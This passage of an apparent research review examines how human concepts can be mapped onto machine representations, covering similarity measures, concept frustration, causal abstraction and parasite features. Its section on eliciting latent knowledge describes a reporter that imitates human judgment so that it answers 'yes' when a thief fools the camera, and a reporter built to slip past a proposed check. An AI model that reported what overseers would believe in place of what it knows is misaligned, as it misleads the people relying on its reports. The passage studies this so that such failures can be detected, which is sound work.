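| Translation, picture by picture | 0.728 | 0.217 |
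| Consistency, picture by picture | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Translation, in distribution | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Consistency, in distribution | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| Both, picture by picture | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Both, with 1 picture in 100 paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Training for translation produced only a little consistency, and training for consistency did not improve translation. A few known pairs made a large difference. Matching 1 picture in 100 directly and the rest in distribution gave scores on both measures at least as good as pairing every picture. Another popular shortcut, training a map so that translating there and back returns the original vector, failed, with scores of 0.072 for translation and zero for consistency. A map that swapped cats and dogs would also pass that test, because swapping them twice restores the original.

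These conditions don't use any human vocabulary. People took part only in checking the scores. They saw the images that most strongly activated a concept in one model, then picked which of two sets of images belonged to the matching concept in another model. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for concepts with good alignment scores as for those with bad ones. This suggests that the score measures something people can see, but two machines could share a concept that no person has. Applying the four conditions to a person and a machine would require an encoder and a decoder for the person's concepts, which nobody has.

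### When the vocabulary lacks a concept

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, consider what happens when the person's vocabulary is incomplete. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. This person expects that getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But a traveller who goes down towards the centre of a round Earth gets closer to both. A machine that represented depth would relate the two distances in a way that made no sense to someone without that concept.

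Let s₁₂ be the similarity between two known concepts in the machine's representation, and let s₁₃ and s₂₃ be their similarities to a direction the machine learned on its own. The known concepts are frustrated if s₁₂ and the product s₁₃ × s₂₃ have opposite signs. In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so s₁₂ is negative, but depth opposes both distances, so the product is positive. The strength of the frustration is the largest magnitude the product reaches for any such direction. Parisini and colleagues borrowed the idea from physics, where the interaction between two magnetic spins can favor pointing the same way or opposite ways, and three spins are frustrated if no arrangement satisfies all their interactions.

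One definition of similarity counts only differences relevant to a task. It uses an ordinary network trained on the task and, for each input, the vector g that shows how strongly each number in the activation affects the answer. The similarity of two directions u and v is proportional to uᵀFv, where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over inputs for which the network's probability p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

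In 50 simulations of a search for treasure, this measure gave an average frustration of 0.198 on a round Earth and 0.126 on a flat one (p < 0.01). Ordinary cosine similarity did not distinguish the two cases. A positive score alone does not show that a concept is missing, because the flat Earth's score is well above zero even though depth is unrelated to the two distances there.

A larger experiment used 600 artificial data sets. A concept bottleneck model's average accuracy was 0.783 when the unknown concepts were independent of the known ones, 0.718 when they were correlated consistently, and 0.699 when they were correlated in a frustrating way. An ordinary network scored about 0.94 in every case. Parisini and colleagues conclude that frustration limits bottleneck models. It does seem to lower accuracy, but most of the drop from 0.783 also occurred when the correlations were consistent.

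Nor does their theory explain the drop. They show that the best possible accuracy from the known concepts is

½ + (1/π) arctan √(S/R),

where S is the variation in the task that the known concepts predict and R is the rest. If S equals R, the accuracy is 0.75. R was the same in all three conditions, and by their own figures S was usually larger when the concepts were correlated, because the known concepts then gave clues about the unknown ones. The formula therefore implies that accuracy should usually have risen. The bottleneck models also predicted the known concepts themselves much less accurately when there were correlations, which suggests that the models had trouble learning them.

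Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. In one, a model used how positive and how negative a news headline was to judge whether it was sarcastic, but lacked the concept of sentiment intensity. In the other, a model used white upper parts and a gull-like shape to tell gulls from terns, but lacked the concept of a solid wing pattern. Adding the missing concept reduced average frustration from 0.045 to 0.005 for headlines and from 0.068 to 0.006 for birds (p = 0.049 for each). Accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.81 for headlines and from 0.64 to 0.76 for birds, but neither increase was statistically significant. The researchers had picked the three concepts in each task because they formed a frustrating set, so the experiments do not show that the method can discover a concept nobody has thought of.

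Frustration is not always a sign of confusion either. If three people share a cake, a larger slice for one usually leaves less for each of the others, so each pair of sizes is opposed. Someone who knew about only two slices would count as frustrated by the third, but would not have to rethink what a slice is.

The idea is still useful because it shows a limit of matching names one at a time. One machine variable could correctly track distance to the North Pole and another distance to the South Pole, while the person still misunderstood how the two distances were related. Perhaps the person should then change their concepts, but a definition that treats H as fixed does not allow for this.

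### Where the human concepts come from

Marconato and colleagues describe the concepts in H as "understandable by definition", since H consists of whatever concepts the person already uses. They therefore define the map but not the human concept, which is reasonable if the aim is to define communication with that person. Parisini and colleagues likewise begin with a list of known concepts. In their sarcasm experiment, another neural network, a sentiment classifier, supplied the values of these "human" concepts. Barbiero and colleagues take the person's rule of inference as given, along with the sentences and the objects that satisfy them.

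This matters because no one can test a map to H until H is a particular mathematical object. In Marconato and colleagues' definition, H is a list of variables whose values a person reads off an observation. The list can include "pet" and "fish", but the definition doesn't determine whether "pet fish" is a separate variable or something the person computes from those two. A machine could match both words and still be wrong about pet fish such as guppies. The values a person reads off can be random, which would allow for people who change their minds about whether bookends are furniture. But the list doesn't account for context, so a cook who counts squid as fish in the kitchen but not in a biology lesson would need two lists.

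In practice, researchers learn about H from labels. Marconato and colleagues warn that labels from crowd workers or language models may not match the user's concepts, and they recommend collecting some labels from the user. Even then, a test of the map compares the machine only with the user's answers. This matters little for the shape of a sprite, because people can see whether a label is right. For "fair", a machine could have one variable perfectly aligned with one side's answers about the $80 and another with the other side's, just as two probes could fit them. Both maps would be correct under the definition, each for its own user, but that wouldn't show whether the two users share a concept.

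## How similar human and machine representations are when measured

Few studies check people and real systems against conditions as strict as isolation or concept consistency. Most give both the same items, such as pictures of everyday objects, and score how similarly the two represent them. Interpreting such a score requires knowing which differences it ignores.

### The main measures

The usual measures compare how items relate to each other in a person's representation with how they relate in a machine's. Researchers cannot compare the two number by number, because there is no reason to expect, say, the third number in a machine's vector to match anything in particular in a person.

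In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a researcher measures how dissimilar each pair of items is for a person and for a machine, then correlates the two lists. If the items are represented as points and dissimilarity is the straight-line distance between them, shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling either set of points doesn't change the score. With a rank correlation, the score also stays the same under any stretching that keeps the distances in the same order.

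Procrustes fitting uses the points themselves. The researcher shifts, rotates and resizes the machine's points until they lie as close as possible to the person's. The score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps that remain)/(sum of squared distances of the person's points from their centre).

It ignores whatever changes the fitting can make, and both sets of points need the same number of dimensions.

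Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two tables of dot products. After shifting each set of points so that its average is zero, let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of items i and j for the person, and Lᵢⱼ the same for the machine. In its simplest form,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

summed over all i and j. This ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and changes in overall size, but not a stretch along one axis. If four items lie at the corners of a square for the person and at the corners of a rectangle three times as long as it is wide for the machine, CKA falls from 1 to 0.78.

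A fourth measure, mutual nearest neighbours, is more local. For each item, the researcher lists the k items most similar to it, once for the person and once for the machine, and calculates what proportion of the k items are on both lists. The score is the average of these proportions. The score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are.

### High scores with different boundaries

Suppose a person and a machine each arrange three foods on a line, with an apple at 0 and a carrot at 10. The person places a tomato at 4.5 and the machine places it at 5.5. If each groups the tomato with the closer food, the person calls it a fruit and the machine calls it a vegetable. Yet RSA gives a correlation of 0.94, and CKA and Procrustes fitting both give 0.99. The neighbour measure reflects this disagreement better. With k = 1 it falls to two thirds, because the tomato has a different nearest neighbour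 in each arrangement.

Even the neighbour measure can miss a disagreement, because none of these measures takes the boundary of a concept as an input. If the person and the machine both placed the tomato at 5, but the person stopped calling things fruit at 4 and the machine stopped at 6, they would disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit, yet all four scores would be perfect.

A few disagreements about borderline items barely affect the score, because most pairs in a typical set are easy to judge, such as a lion and a banjo. Larger sets of items make this problem worse.

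### Object concepts in language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two models the 4.7 million odd-one-out questions from THINGS-data. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names and short descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 photographs. They then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices, using the method that had produced 66 dimensions for people.

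Thirty-one of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. This is a weak threshold, since at 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other. The matching dimensions included ones for animals, food and electronics. People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that neither model matched. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock.

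The paper also reports correlations of 0.71 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0.85 for Gemini. These measure how well each model's 66 dimensions predict that model's own judgments about 48 objects, not the model's agreement with people.

A model's measured similarity to people can depend heavily on the method used. Du and colleagues found that similarities inferred from the choices of Qwen2-VL, an open model that processes images and text, correlated at 0.70 with human similarities. Similarities calculated from the angles between its internal image vectors correlated at 0.42. These vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, so the language part may account for some of the model's similarity to people. For Llama 3.1, which processes only text, the two methods gave correlations of 0.51 and 0.49.

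*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap similar to ChatGPT-3.5's missing colours across about 4,442 words. It compares human ratings with those of models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The models resembled people on features that do not depend on the senses or on movement, and much less on features that do. The missing colours may therefore not be due only to short descriptions, which need not say that a tomato is red.

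Researchers can also examine the vector a model forms just before it names a concept. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 example definitions paired with words, followed by a definition such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model had to supply the word. Its accuracy rose from 79.5% with one example to 89.5% with 24.

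Changing the examples had little effect on how the model arranged the concepts. The arrangement with 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the arrangement with 120. The researchers describe this structure as independent of context, but the contexts differed only in which definitions came first. They did not include changes of setting, such as cooking, where squid may count as fish.

The vectors correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of word similarity, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word a single vector. On the THINGS triplets, their odd one out matched people's choice 52% of the time, a little over halfway from chance to the limit set by disagreement between people. Among 66 other open models, those that arranged concepts more similarly to LLaMA 3 tended to do better on other tests of language and reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

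### Which models most resemble people

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or to a car. The researchers turned each model's answers into points in a 30-dimensional space and fitted them to the human points by the Procrustes method.

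Models that had undergone instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, were more like people (t = 5.11, p < 0.001). Larger attention heads, the parts of a network that combine information from different words, also predicted greater similarity. The number of parameters had little influence. Instruction tuning may have changed the models' concepts or made them better at answering the question, and a method based on answers cannot easily separate these effects.

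Training on images as well as text also made little difference. Du and colleagues did find greater similarity between Gemini Pro Vision and people, but Gemini received a photograph of each object during the test, whereas the 77 models received only words. Pictures may help mainly when a model is given them during the test.

Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 emotion words, which makes theirs one of the few studies to go beyond physical objects. Emotion words are still quite different from evaluative concepts such as "fair" or "harm".

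ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and LLaMA 3 are much older than the strongest systems of 2026, so these figures may be out of date. Newer systems are not necessarily closer to people, though, since Studdiford and colleagues found that no standard test of ability fully accounted for which models were most human-like.

### Correcting vision models

Researchers can also train a model so that its similarity judgments are closer to people's. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) learned a linear transformation of a large vision model's vectors that best reproduced human choices on THINGS, including how uncertain people were. They used this "teacher" model to produce similarity judgments for ten million triplets of new photographs, then trained other vision models to match those judgments.

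To test the results, the researchers collected new human judgments on three kinds of triplets. Some triplets came from broadly different categories, some came from within one category, and the rest had two photographs of the same class of thing and one of another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which models chose the same odd one out as most people did.

| Kind of triplet | Before correction | After correction | Agreement between people |
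|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Within one category | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70.4 to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

A model can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, because it only has to match the majority answer, and individuals often differ from the majority. An image classifier had the lowest score for broad categories, 36.1%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Before the correction, it placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the correction, it placed them close to other animals.

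Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that vision models capture fine distinctions well and broad ones poorly. Their figures support the claim about broad distinctions more clearly, since most uncorrected models also did poorly within a category. The models did best at telling classes apart, which many of them had been trained to do. But a high score on that task does not mean that a model draws the boundary where people do. Two clear photographs of chairs and one of a cucumber would test whether a model can tell chairs from cucumbers, but not whether it agrees with people about borderline cases, such as whether bookends are furniture.

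The correction also improved the models' accuracy at recognising a new class from one labelled photograph in 32 of 40 comparisons. The models' uncertainty about triplets more closely matched people's. For broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better uncorrected vision models but did clearly worse than the corrected ones. This is some evidence that the gap did not disappear as models became more capable. However, the correction is towards the average person, and the researchers acknowledge that it ignores context and that people may differ systematically from each other.

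### Who did what to whom

Comparing representations of single objects is a limited test, because people also combine concepts in sentences such as "the dog chased the cat". Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, examined how four language models represent such sentences. Overall, the models' representations of two sentences were no more similar when the same character did the chasing than when the characters swapped roles.

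The measure could be part of the explanation, because a small but important difference between two vectors may barely change it. Suppose a network gives one sentence the vector (10, 10, 1) and the other (10, 10, −1), where the first two numbers record which animals are involved and the third records which one did the chasing. The cosine between the vectors is 0.99, although the third number identifies the chaser perfectly. But Denning and colleagues also looked for the roles in smaller parts of the models' activations and found limited evidence there, with clear evidence only in some attention heads, which tracked the roles even when the grammar changed.

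So these models can extract the roles, but the roles have little effect on how the models represent the sentence. When McCoy and colleagues edited who did what in GPT-OSS's activations, however, its output usually changed as intended. They tested a different model, mostly on sentences that followed fixed templates, and they looked for roles directly instead of measuring overall similarity. Any of these might explain why the results differ.

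Word order affects how people's brains represent a sentence as a whole. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned the brains of 30 people as they read 108 sentences designed to separate the effect of sentence structure from that of word meaning. They used RSA to compare activity in language areas with the representations of eight transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and eleven other models of meaning. The transformers captured the effect of word order poorly.

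This result matters for any attempt to find human concepts in a machine, because a machine could arrange "dog", "cat" and "chase" much as people do and still differ in how it represents a thought that combines them.

### Impossible events

*Shades of Zero* (2025) reports that people readily distinguish two "modal" categories, impossible events and inconceivable ones, although they rate the likelihood of both as close to zero. Drying clothes with a block of ice is impossible, for example, while drying them with a Tuesday is inconceivable because it does not make sense. A machine that represented only an event's probability would miss this distinction.

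*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) looked inside language models for directions that separate one kind of event from another. These directions distinguished the kinds better than the probabilities the models gave to sentences describing the events, and they reflected how people sort the same events.

This agreement does not show that a model relies on the distinction when it writes. The directions also emerged at different stages of training and at different model sizes, so a result from one model may not hold for a smaller one. *Is This Just Fantasy?* also suggests that people separate the impossible from the inconceivable by what they can imagine. This hypothesis comes from a study of machines and still needs to be tested in an experiment with people.

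### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on one representation, whatever data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. On their account, pictures and sentences are different projections of one reality, and networks that model either well end up with similar statistical models of it. Their main evidence was that the more capable a language model was, the more closely its arrangement of captions matched vision models' arrangement of the corresponding pictures.

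In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models could appear more similar even if they aren't. One is that their vectors have more dimensions. With a fixed number of items, CKA gives unrelated vectors a score above zero, and the score rises with the number of dimensions. The neighbour measure mostly avoids this problem. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated models share about 1% of their neighbours, regardless of how many dimensions their vectors have.

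The other reason is the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 chances of a high score, and two with 30 layers give 900.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole search many times. This shows how high the best match gets by chance. If t is the score that only 5% of the shuffled searches exceed, and s is the real score, the corrected score is

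(s − t)/(1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes about 0.14.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of models. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the vision models included versions of CLIP and DINOv2. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed at about 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, a weaker form of the original. The correction weakens the evidence for wider convergence but doesn't rule out such convergence, because a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero.

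*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. CKA covers all the items and depends on distances, while the neighbour measure covers only nearby items and ignores distances. The paper introduces a measure that covers all the items but ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each model, then counts how many links the two models share. For the apple, tomato and carrot, the person and the machine have the same two links, so the score would be perfect.

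By this measure, models converged as they became more capable, even after the correction for chance. You et al. conclude that the convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But the measure itself depends partly on local neighbourhoods, because the shortest set of links always joins each item to its nearest neighbour. At least half of the links are therefore local, and agreement about neighbours could produce much of the score.

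They also tested how far the models agree about distances, by giving each shared link the weight

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂|/τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for scale, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. Agreement weakened as the test became stricter, and the trend with capability flattened. But the stricter settings demand a great deal. If two lengths differ by 10%, the link has a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1 and only 0.00007 when τ is 0.01, which the paper calls a moderate setting. Two people's judgments of similarity would probably fail such a test too.

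These studies compare machines with other machines. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that, under the hypothesis, if brains share the common representation, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains. The behavioural evidence on this is mixed. More capable models seem to arrange concepts more alike, but Studdiford and colleagues found that model size, one of the factors that should drive convergence, had little influence on similarity to people.

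Even complete convergence would have more than one explanation. The models learned from photographs people took and text people wrote, so they may be converging on how people describe the world rather than on the only good way to describe it. This would still help researchers find human concepts in today's models, but it would give them less reason to expect those concepts in a system that learned mainly from other data.

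There is also a philosophical objection, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects to the "disjunction problem". Suppose a network enters a certain internal state when it processes a picture of a dog, and sometimes when the picture shows a fox at dusk. The state might mean "dog", so that the network is mistaken about the foxes, or it might mean "dog, or fox at dusk", so that it makes no mistake. A second network could have a state with the same neighbours at the same distances, but this match would not settle what either state means, because the same question arises about both. *The Concept of Representation in ML* therefore recommends studying what a system uses a representation for when it performs a task.

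## What would show that a map is faithful

Researchers can check a map between human and machine concepts by comparing its outputs with people's judgments, but only in cases that people can judge. A map can also match those judgments without capturing anything else the machine has learned.

### A translator and a mimic

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a video of the vault and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. If the predicted video includes that picture, the predictor's internal state must somehow reflect the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting such information out of the predictor.

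A natural first attempt is to train a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply the answers for easy cases. At least two kinds of reporter would learn these perfectly:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
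- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

If people judge 1,000 easy videos correctly, both reporters, the translator and the simulator, score 1,000. But when a plan puts a convincing picture in front of the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If five of the 1,000 videos fooled the people who labelled them, the simulator would still score 1,000 but the translator only 995, so training would favour the simulator.

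One proposed remedy is to reward a reporter when its answers vary with the predictor's internal state, which a simple simulator mostly ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers would then depend on the state without reporting what the state represents.

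Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate rather than simulate, because the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and the labels alone do not rule out a simulator.

### Extending a concept automatically

A more ambitious aim is an automatic procedure that learns a concept from easy cases and extends it safely to hard ones. One argument suggests that no such procedure exists, although nobody has turned it into a proof:

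1. The procedure receives correct answers to a factual question for a limited set of easy cases, and produces a reporter.
2. The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.
3. Adding its new "yes" cases to the easy set and running the procedure again produces a reporter that reaches further. No reporter in the series gives a false "yes", so people can trust them all.
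4. If another step is always possible, the process stops only when it has covered every case.
5. Some of these cases are so strange that the right way to extend the concept depends on what people value.
6. The easy cases contained no information about values, so the procedure had no way to learn them.

A surgical robot might turn a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because its body could not use ordinary food. "Healthy" should therefore not cover this dog, while "diamond" can safely cover a mirror-image diamond. The difference depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds. Someone who labelled ordinary cases might never have heard of mirror-image molecules.

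The argument relies on two strong assumptions. The question must have a true answer in every case, and for each larger set there must be a predictor whose internal state makes another step possible. The second becomes harder to believe as the cases become stranger. Even if every step succeeds, the process may not reach every case. If the easy set covers cases up to difficulty 1, and later rounds extend the limit by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the process never gets past difficulty 2.

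A defender of automatic procedures can also have the reporter answer only clear cases and refuse the rest. The usual reply is that deciding which cases are clear also requires knowledge of people's values. But a reporter that refused more cases than necessary could still be useful if it identified some plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt guarantees that cover every possible case, but not to doubt that a map could be faithful over a limited range.

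### When the map does the work

Another approach is to change the machine's internal state and see what happens, which causal abstraction makes precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that corresponding changes to the two have corresponding effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this definition to answer the philosophical question of when a physical system carries out a computation. Critics argued that earlier answers made it trivial to claim that a system does so, because they required only some mapping between the system's states and the computation's.

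A hypothetical network takes two pairs of letters and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Given AA and BC, it answers "no". A researcher suspects that it follows an algorithm that first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test this, they run the network on DE and BC, copy the part of its activation that seems to record whether the first pair matches, and paste it into the run on AA and BC. In the algorithm, neither pair would now match, so the answer would change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

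The information may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites an activation h as a new list of numbers, φ(h). They swap some of the new numbers and then apply φ in reverse.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if φ can be arbitrarily complex. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

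1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network gives correct answers on the task.

The result follows from the second and third assumptions. Because each input produces a distinct activation, a complex enough map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variable itself. Because every output is reachable, the map can then send the edited list back to an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore match the algorithm even if the network never used the variable.

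The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for untrained transformers, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly every output in practice.

Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that could not do the task. In one, language models from the Pythia family had to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to". The algorithm had a variable for the order in which the names appear. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but complex maps could still align them with the algorithm. The maps even reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. An untrained model has learned nothing about names, so the map must have supplied the structure.

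A small network trained on a task like the one with pairs of letters gave a similar result. Linear maps matched the algorithm less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept the information. Complex maps did not show this pattern, and their accuracy exceeded 80% even when the network was untrained.

However, the theorem only shows that a suitable map exists, not that a researcher could learn one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the sentence task with names they had not used to fit the map, accuracy was low. Testing on new kinds of input therefore exposes at least some of the maps that perform the computation in place of the network.

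### Whether a limit on complexity solves the problem

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. This is partly justified because a layer typically begins by multiplying the activation by a table of weights, so the next layer can readily use anything a linear map can extract. But networks also seem to store some information nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss it. Strict limits on the map can therefore hide real structure, while loose ones can produce a map that shows structure the network doesn't have. This is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper, and they know of no principled way to choose between strict and loose limits.

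*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds the stricter condition that its linear maps may not lengthen any vector, so they cannot amplify a faint trace into a strong signal. This rules out some suspicious maps, but it is still a choice about which maps to accept. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging such choices by how well they support generalisation and prediction, which seems more promising than treating simplicity as a virtue in itself.

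Even linear maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a network that records the gender of a sentence's subject but never uses it to choose the verb. To see how a map could make it appear to, let g be −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", let n be −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and let only n affect the verb. A linear map could use the new variables

u = g + n and v = g − n.

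"The man" gives u = −3 and v = −1, while "the woman" gives u = 1 and v = 3. If a researcher pastes the woman's u into the man's sentence, u becomes 1 and v stays at −1. Translating back gives g = 0 and n = 1, so the verb changes from "is" to "are". The verb changes because replacing u also changes n, but the result makes gender appear to control the verb. The paper reports such "parasite features" in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that success under intervention is necessary for a faithful map but not sufficient.

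A limit on complexity could also favour the wrong reporter in the vault example. As the predictor becomes more sophisticated, the translation into human terms may have to become longer, while a simulation of human judgment need not grow as fast. Complexity limits therefore work well against maps that memorise answers, but poorly against maps that imitate people.

### Concepts without a counterpart

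A faithful translation also needs something to translate into. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that machines have concepts for which people have no word, and that people have concepts machines lack. Its example of a machine concept without a human word is a famous move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and people still do not know what general idea, if any, lay behind it.

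"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" proposes inventing words. A researcher adds a vector for a new word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only that vector until prompts containing the word produce the intended behaviour. The paper creates words for human ideas of length and variety in answers, and one for what the model rates as a good answer. Giving a new name to a feature that resembles "sentiment" also discourages researchers from assuming that it is the human concept.

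A long description in existing words could be faithful to a concept that has no word of its own. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people could hardly discuss houses if they had to describe one each time, but this shows only that new words are convenient. A concept that people could not learn from any description would be a more serious obstacle to faithfulness.

Some machine concepts are learnable. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal states for new chess concepts. They kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples and that did not appear in human games. Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

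| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, although the teaching failed for one concept. With so few players, practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the gain. Choosing AlphaZero's moves also does not prove that a player has AlphaZero's concept, because a different idea might lead to the same moves.

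Asking a model to explain its own concepts has a similar weakness. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) had models describe what newly learned words meant, then tested whether putting each description in a prompt produced the same behaviour as the word itself. Some descriptions worked even though they seemed unrelated to the concept, and the paper calls these "machine-only synonyms". A description can therefore produce the right behaviour in a model and still mislead a person who reads it.

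A machine that lacks a human concept such as harm may instead represent several substitutes for it, such as injuries, complaints and lawsuits. A map built from these could fit most labelled cases but miss a harm that nobody complained about. Researchers could try to teach the machine "harm" as a new word, but the training examples would not settle what the word means in cases unlike them.

### Seven criteria, tested on "harm"

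Several tests together can rule out many of these imitations of a faithful map, but no single test rules out all of them. Suppose a language model reviews treatment plans for a hospital, and a researcher has used labelled stories about assaults and accidents to fit a map from the model's activations to "harm".

| Criterion | A test for "harm" | Measurable today? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on new and unusual cases | Fraud, and poisonings that the labellers cannot detect | Only if somebody knows the answer |
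| Correct response to intervention | Remove the poison from a story, or raise the "harm" variable | Yes, but some false maps pass |
| Preserved inferences and combinations | "Harmless", "harm reduction" | Yes, but only one at a time |
| Preserved borderline uncertainty | Cases on which people disagree or change their minds | Yes |
| Bounded complexity | Fit the same kind of map to an untrained network | Yes, but nobody agrees on the limit |
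| Stability under retraining | Train the model again from a new random start | Yes, but at great cost for large models |
| A stated answer to whose concept it is | Name the people and say what they know | No, because it is a choice |

Test cases need to differ in kind from the cases used to build the map. Another thousand assaults would show little, but a painful operation that saves a patient would show whether the map had learned "injury" instead of "harm". To catch a human simulator, researchers can give labellers a false medical record and keep the true one. If the model has evidence of a fatal overdose that the labellers cannot see, a faithful map should output "harm" even though the labellers would not. This test works only for deceptions that somebody has set up or uncovered, and nobody can check the map's answers in cases that no human understands.

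Researchers can test a map by changing the story or by changing the model's activations. Replacing a poison with sugar in the story should lower the "harm" variable and leave others, such as "hospital", mostly unchanged. Raising the "harm" variable directly should make the model object to the plan, not merely write in a gloomier tone. *Parasite Features* shows why success here is not decisive. Researchers can also check whether the edited activations resemble any that real stories produce. In the example with "man" and "woman", the edit set g to 0, a value that neither word produces.

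Inferences are harder to test thoroughly because there is no complete list of them. An easy one is that if a plan harms a patient, somebody is worse off in some respect. "Harm reduction" is more difficult because it includes giving clean needles to people who inject drugs, which a map that translated each word separately might classify as harm. We can score each case by checking whether inference and translation commute, but somebody has to choose the cases.

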